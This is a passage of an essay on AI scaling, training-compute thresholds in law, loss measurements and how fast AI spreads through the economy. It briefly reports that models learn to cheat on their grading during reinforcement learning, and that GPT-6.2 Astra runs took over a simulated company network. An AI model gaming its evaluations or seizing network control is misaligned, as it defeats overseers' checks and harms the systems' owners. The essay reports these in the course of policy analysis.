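John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. He thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from McCarthy's computer files that he presumably wrote, argues against Moravec. According to the note, there was no guarantee that the ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking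 for.

Speed alone may achieve little. Samuel calculated that playing out every possible game of checkers would take 10²¹ centuries. A computer a billion times as fast would still need 10¹² centuries. Translation programs that followed hand-written rules ran more quickly on a faster machine but made the same mistakes.

Chess supports Moravec's view. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Its basic method, searching ahead and scoring positions, dated from the 1950s. This worked because a chess program plays better when it looks further ahead, but for most of what people do, nobody had a method that improved so reliably with more computing.

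McCarthy also claimed that a 1970s computer could be as intelligent as a person if someone programmed it well enough. That claim looks much weaker now, because fifty years later nobody has come close to writing such a program.

### Neural networks

The missing method turned out to be an old one, the neural network. A neural network is a very long formula containing numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer adjusts to reduce the errors in the formula's output. Samuel had to choose which features of the board his program considered, but a neural network learns its own features from examples. Researchers had known a good way to adjust the weights since the 1980s, but their networks were too small to be much use for most problems.

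In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million parameters to recognise what was in a photograph. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. In the main annual image-recognition contest, the right label was missing from their network's five best guesses about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. They used some new techniques, but their network differed from those of the 1980s mainly in its size, the speed of the cards and the 1.2 million labelled photographs available for training. Moravec had therefore been right that researchers needed fast enough machines to find out which ideas worked.

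Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual measure of their performance is the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model given the first three words assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that word is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. At a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The average loss over many tokens measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better.

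In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose by a factor of many millions. Every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. A developer could therefore train some small models, extend the curve, and estimate what a far more expensive model would achieve before paying for it. This made it much easier to justify spending large sums on a single model. It also supplied the link between computing power and results that Moravec's argument had lacked.

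### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations. To find out how to change each parameter, it works backwards through the network, which takes about four more. Some newer models use only part of the network for each token, so only the parameters in that part count.

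Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁵.

### The scaling formula of 2022

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. To find the best balance, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

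L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

| Term | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss of the trained model | |
| E | Loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word | 1.69 |
| A ÷ Nᵅ | Extra loss because the model has only N parameters | 406 ÷ N⁰·³⁴ |
| B ÷ Dᵝ | Extra loss because it trained on only D tokens | 411 ÷ D⁰·²⁸ |

DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula implied that it was too big for the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, for about the same compute:

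| Model | E | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests with the same compute, so the improvement came from a better method. The best balance between model size and training data was about 20 tokens for each parameter.

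The formula is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published values fitted DeepMind's data poorly, and they estimated E to be closer to 1.82. Developers also stopped aiming for 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of customers, and that saving can outweigh less efficient training. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated that the leading models use up to 100 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

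Developers could forecast a larger model's loss, but not what the model would be able to do. They could predict a loss of 1.8, for example, without knowing whether a model with that loss could write a working program or find a flaw in someone else's.

### OpenAI's loss record

For several years the leading companies kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki admitted that this would help competitors but thought AI developers urgently needed a shared measure for safety standards. The paper covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on internal code that it had kept out of their training. All the losses are for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

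Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, which meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year (e⁰·⁰²²) and then by about 17% a year (e⁰·¹⁵⁶). The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

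The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the company had reportedly failed for two years to scale up pretraining before solving the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of research and a large amount of unused computing power almost at once. Anthropic's record, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), supports this explanation. Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and its speed-up in 2026 is less clear than OpenAI's. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

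Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself, an early step in the process Good described. Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of better training methods, perhaps as soon as 2027. If OpenAI was instead only catching up, its loss should soon return to a slower decline.

The break could also be partly a measurement error. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI's test set was small, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot explain a break in 2026. But it made tokens longer and therefore harder to predict, which may have hidden some progress in the flat years.

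Loss can stay flat while capability rises. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Similarly, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also taught o3 to reason at length before answering.

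The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but neither METR's index of capabilities nor Epoch AI's showed a matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and that this can raise test scores even when loss barely moves.

### How much is due to compute?

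Better methods let developers reach the same result with less compute. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and new methods need only a third as much for the same result, the model should be as good as one trained with 15 times the compute by last year's methods. One way to divide the credit is to compare the two factors on a logarithmic scale:

share due to compute = ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) = 59%

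The 5 is the yearly growth in training compute for the largest language models since 2020. The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the other factor, which give similar shares:

| Estimate of better methods | Compute needed for the same result | Share of progress due to more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Halves every 8 months | 61% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Falls threefold a year | 59% |
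| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Falls about fourfold a year | 54% |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei described his figure as a guess, and the estimates cover different years and define "the same result" differently.

Small-scale experiments give a slower rate. Patel and Han trained models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training procedures made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these improvements made training 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. At least for small models, much of the progress in "methods" therefore came from choosing and cleaning the text.

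But GPT-6 Astra used almost 100 million times as much compute as these experiments, and some methods are worthwhile only in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a new design that saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer would need both the design and the compute to get most of the benefit, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Patel and Han add that many of the best designs were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

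More compute therefore probably accounts for somewhat more than half of pretraining progress since 2020, though the margin of error is wide. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same calculation for the 2026 break because, as Raschka notes, the company's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used.

### Why governments count compute

Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, but it is useful to lawmakers because developers can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Anyone can copy a method or a text collection, but training also takes thousands of physical chips, and, as the American export controls showed, only a few companies make the best ones. In Our World in Data's chart of 1,102 notable models, the seven with the highest known compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

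An inspector can also check a developer's reported number of operations against the hardware it used. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16,000 of them would need about 69 days to do 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company claimed a tenth of that total after running the same chips for the same time, the inspector would have good reason to question the figure. Berkeley's inspectors of 1949 would have had the much harder task of working out what each program was for.

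President Biden used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had adopted a lower threshold in its AI Act, and California followed in September 2025 with a law called SB 53:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
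| What the developer must do | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Extra duties for the largest companies | None | Above $500 million in yearly revenue, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
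| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold but below California's, which GPT-6 Astra exceeds more than ninefold. Neither law prohibits exceeding its threshold. A model above the European threshold is only presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. METR's *Notes* lists a guide for laboratory staff that covers these rules, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

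### Better methods and fixed numbers

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 years

After another 2.1 years it will need 10²⁴, and its developer will be below both thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it.

Falling prices cause the opposite problem. Renting H100s at $2 an hour each, a company could do 10²⁵ operations for about $14 million. If chips keep doing 1.49 times as much per dollar each year, the same run will cost about $2 million in five years. By then many ordinary firms could cross the European threshold with models far less capable than the best. The Commerce Department had the same problem with computer exports and could deal with it by raising its threshold, but raising the European one would leave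 even more of the newly efficient models below it.

Both laws also exclude the compute a model uses when it answers. They count only the compute used for training, which can include reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer without getting closer to the threshold.

The best defence of the thresholds is that they are only used to select models for testing, which then has to establish how dangerous each model is. A rough number is adequate for that purpose if somebody keeps it up to date. The European Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

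Pachocki proposes replacing compute with loss, at least in agreements between companies. They would set common limits and promise not to cross one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a limit on loss would not go out of date the way a compute limit does. But loss is harder to compare between companies, because their models divide text differently and train on different data. Kaplan also objects that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to cheat on their grading. A limit based on loss alone would have treated o3 as no more advanced than GPT-4o.

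## Whether AI will spread as slowly as computers did

Training compute and loss help to predict what a model can do, but a model affects the economy only when people use it. Computers took decades to have much economic effect. In July 1987 Robert Solow, who had sat on the automation commission of 1966, wrote in *The New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by almost 3% a year until 1973, but by 1987 it was growing only about half as fast, even though calculation had been getting cheaper for forty years.

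If AI spreads as slowly as computers did, workers will have time to retrain, and people will find many of its faults before much depends on it. There will be less time for both if it spreads much faster.

### Why computers took so long

One reason is that there were too few of them. A type of equipment adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of national income:

contribution to growth = share of income × growth of the stock

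If computers generate 1% of national income and firms expand their stock of computers by 20% a year, that adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual output growth. In the early 1990s computers still made up only about 2% of the value of American firms' equipment and buildings.

The statistics also missed some of the gains. Until 1999 American statisticians estimated much of banks' output from the hours their staff worked. If cash machines let a bank serve the same customers with fewer tellers, its measured output fell along with the hours, so its measured productivity hardly changed.

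The economic historian Paul David gave a third reason in 1990, when he compared the computer with the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through a long overhead shaft and belts. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still worked well.

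According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's paper, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took about twenty more years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth then rose by five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that rise to the spread of motors.

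Computers were slow to raise productivity. American productivity growth returned to nearly 3% a year in about 1995, partly because firms such as large retailers had reorganised their work around computers. It stayed there for about a decade, then slowed again. Steam had taken even longer. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains came only after 1830 because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

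| Technology | Starting point | Clear effect on national productivity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's first commercial engines, 1776 | After 1830 | More than 50 years |
| Electricity | Central power stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial machines, 1951 | About 1995 | 44 years |
| Computers, dated from the microprocessor | 1971 | About 1995 | 24 years |

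The lag for computers depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the lag as substantial for steam and electricity but not for information technology, which fits a later starting date. These three cases give some reason to expect a shorter lag for AI, though they are too few to establish a trend.

### The productivity J-curve

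Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined the second and third reasons in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Reorganising a firm is an investment, but national statistics omit most of this investment.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It adopts new software and, for two years, moves some staff from serving customers to rewriting its procedures and training everyone else. After that, each employee can do 20% more work.

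| Year | Staff serving customers | Staff reorganising | Sales | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | $8 million | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $12 million | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Measured productivity falls by a fifth and then jumps by 50% in one year, although the real improvement is 20%. On a graph, measured productivity looks like a J. The firm gave up $3 million of sales to gain $2 million a year, so the reorganisation pays for itself in eighteen months. But for two years an outsider would conclude that the software had made the firm less efficient.

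The three economists estimated the hidden investment from share prices, since investors pay more for a firm whose procedures and skills will earn money later. By their estimate, counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

This method assumes that investors value firms correctly, which they did not in the technology boom of 1999. The theory also gives supporters of a disappointing technology an excuse, because they can always say that the benefits are still to come. A dip in productivity is therefore not evidence that a boom will follow.

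Some inventions raise productivity growth only while people are adopting them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example. Once everyone has light bulbs, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. A general-purpose technology has longer-lasting effects because it leads to further inventions. AI might also speed up research itself and so raise growth for even longer.

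### Garfinkel on gradual change and revolution

Ben Garfinkel, who studied these precedents at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity or the computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and at different times in different places, because many obstacles delay their use.

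He makes an exception for AI that replaces human labour in most kinds of work. The closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Before 1700, income per person in England took about four centuries to double. By the middle of the nineteenth century it was doubling in about sixty years. Economists who expect a similar change from AI usually reason that a firm buying more machines today eventually runs short of people to work with them. If AI could do those people's jobs, a country could enlarge its workforce by building more chips, and use part of the extra output to build still more.

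Garfinkel does not think AI has to spread suddenly. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he noted that AI has gained abilities a few at a time. By the time one system can do everything a person can, other systems may already do most things better than people. Developers would then probably see small safety failures before large ones. He admitted that warning is not enough, since governments have known about climate change for decades and still handle it badly.

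### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people can keep control of it, as they have of other powerful tools, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

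A World Bank presentation by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages, each with its own sources of delay:

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor that uses the model | Reliability lags behind ability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with it | Users have to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
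| Adaptation | Firms and laws change to suit it | Organisations and institutions move slowly |

Reliability is a major obstacle to the spread of AI because small error rates compound over long tasks. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Institutions can delay adoption for much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

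They also warn against measuring AI's spread by counting users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, twice the share that had used personal computers three years after they went on sale. But in the same survey, generative AI was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive during those hours, total productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. Personal computers also cost thousands of dollars, so people who bought one probably used it a lot.

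Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI will not remove these delays, because the causes lie outside the technology. For the same reason, they say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of their view. This is consistent, but it means that only rapid change in the economy, not test scores, could count against their economic forecast.

### Slow adoption and fast attacks

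Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm, so they do not claim that slow adoption protects people from misuse. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs that took over a simulated company network needed no new laws, business plan or staff training.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread on the internet, software companies learned to test and patch their products and paid people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker used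 AI. They oppose relying on restrictions on AI models, which they think would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most and would require more and more government power to enforce.

The case for resilience is strong because resilience measures help against dangers from any source, but the case against restrictions is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, but only a few companies can make the chips that the largest training runs need. Their argument is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can already download. A delay of a few months could also be useful if hospitals used the time to install patches, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little to prepare.

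### Machines that do the adopting

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI may take a long time to change the labour market, but objects that the slowness of institutions is not evidence about AI itself. Electric motors could not redesign factories, so factory owners had to do it themselves. An AI agent, however, might write the new software, rewrite the procedures and train the staff. It might even take over a job as it stands, as a new employee does, leaving the firm little to reorganise.

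The firm in the J-curve example shows how much this could help. Suppose that 16 of its 24 months of reorganisation went on writing software and procedures, and the other 8 on negotiating with staff and waiting for a regulator. If AI does the first part 20 times as fast, the whole job takes

16 ÷ 20 + 8 = 8.8 months

This is a large improvement, but much less than twentyfold. Even infinitely fast AI could not cut the time below 8 months unless the staff and the regulator also moved faster. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting for consent.

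Competition could also shorten the delay. A new company has no old procedures to replace, just as a manufacturer building its first factory in 1920 had no shafts to remove. If such companies can undercut their rivals, slow firms may go out of business instead of adapting. New companies can enter software more easily than medicine or air traffic control, where they need the same permissions as existing firms.

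The critics also dispute the claim that people working with AI will stay ahead of AI working alone. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, which for years beat computers playing alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because it rewards speed of calculation. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critics answer that speed was not the obstacle in predicting the shapes of proteins either, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold raised accuracy to about 90% after it had stalled at about 40%.

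This is good evidence against assuming that people are close to the limit in other fields. It is weaker evidence of how soon a hospital or a bank would act on the results. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* raises a more basic doubt about the precedents. When machines replaced muscles, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains too. As with Leontief's horses, the answer depends on whether there is still work that people do better than AI, or that others prefer a person to do.

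### How far the dispute is about history

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini argue that such disagreements are mostly philosophical, not technical. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". They find that the two groups disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

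Forecasters have disagreed about the third question for decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks this growth follows an S-curve, which starts fast and flattens as it approaches a limit. Early data can't show which of them is right. If 1% of people use a product and the number doubles each year, 8% will use it after three years. On an S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of 100%, the figure is 7.5%. After six years the forecasts are 64% and 39%, but by then much of the change has already happened.

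Extrapolating past growth and fitting S-curves have both produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal output to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but usage has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have more to prove. They cite economists who estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years as ideas get harder to find. At that rate, AI that doubled every researcher's output would offset 13 years of decline, and would have to keep improving to offset more. This is a serious objection to forecasts that only extend past growth, but a weaker one to the idea that AI could multiply the number of researchers, because that number has so far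 depended on how many people a country can train and pay.

Their conclusion that these questions may never have an answer is too strong, because people can disagree about whether a machine is truly intelligent and still measure how much work it does. Their point about risk, however, does not depend on who is right. If governments and companies believe that transformative AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before its rivals do, and that belief may help bring it about.

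### The evidence in 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT's release. The internet reached that number in about 2005, fourteen years after the web opened to the public. The web's early users had to buy computers and wait for telephone companies to lay cables, whereas AI reached people through phones they already had. Access is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but the number of users doesn't measure how much people's work has changed.

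Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, depending on what a survey asks and which firms it covers. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on profits. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most American firms are small, whereas McKinsey's respondents came largely from bigger organisations. Both surveys suggest that firms were trying AI faster than they were reorganising around it.

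In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports, which GDP leaves out. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that pays for foreign equipment, the project adds only $3 billion to GDP. Furman's estimate rose to about 0.6% when he included the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and so more willing to spend.

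Both of these effects come from spending on AI and hopes about it, and neither requires anyone to do their job better. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the dangers of AI, also finds its economic effects normal so far, with unemployment below 5% and average growth.

These figures are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They are much weaker evidence about the next twenty years, because a survey of American factories in 1899 would have found little sign of the changes electric motors were about to bring.

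The companies that develop AI are a better test of the critics' argument, because their staff understand the technology, need few permissions to use it, and gain a lot from working faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since even in an AI laboratory the work that hasn't been automated limits the pace of the whole.

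The evidence is mixed. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn or the company was measuring different things. A steady fall in the share of code changes that need a person, followed by faster progress, would be the clearest early sign that AI can carry out its own adoption. If the share fell but progress did not speed up, the delays would probably have other causes, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take.

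### Could anyone in 1960 have helped?

People who foresee that a technology will change the world may not be able to do anything useful about it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) gives the example of an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today. It is hard to think of anything he could have done. In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel also doubted that someone in the 1950s or 1960s could have had much foreseeable influence on today's AI policy.

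One of his reasons is competition. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a set of answers to readers, he argues that farming spread because groups that refused to farm lost ground to those that did, even though many people seem to have preferred hunting and gathering. Computers spread under similar pressure, and an American president who slowed them down in 1960 would mainly have helped the Soviet Union. Another reason is that early observers don't know what form the technology will take. If Good's proposed association for AI safety had existed in 1970, it would have studied programs that followed written rules, and much of its work would not have applied to neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have foreseen computers.

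Garfinkel's doubts are convincing about the overall course of computing, but less so about particular decisions. In 1968 the American government issued a standard for exchanging dates between its computers that used two digits for the year. Bob Bemer, who had helped create the standard code for storing text, published a warning about such dates in 1971. Two more digits would have filled only 2.5% of an 80-column punched card. A rule phasing in four-digit years during the 1970s would have avoided much of the $100 billion Americans later spent on repairs. The privacy principles of 1973 also led to a law that courts were still applying in 2026.

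Garfinkel and his interviewer both thought genetic engineering was another plausible example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, well before the technology had any large effects. Some of those rules lasted, though by 2020 there were dangerous experiments they did not cover.

In these cases people knew what could go wrong, and some organisation could set a rule that others would follow. Neither was true when Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose, because nobody yet had a powerful learning machine to test or regulate.

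Garfinkel thinks early choices could matter more for AI than they did for farming or steam. If one country or company gained a large lead, it might not have to give up its principles to keep pace with rivals, and AI systems might preserve its decisions for longer than human institutions usually last. He agreed with a reader that this depends on speed. If AI spreads over decades through many competing firms and governments, they will have more time to correct early mistakes but also more chances to abandon early safeguards.
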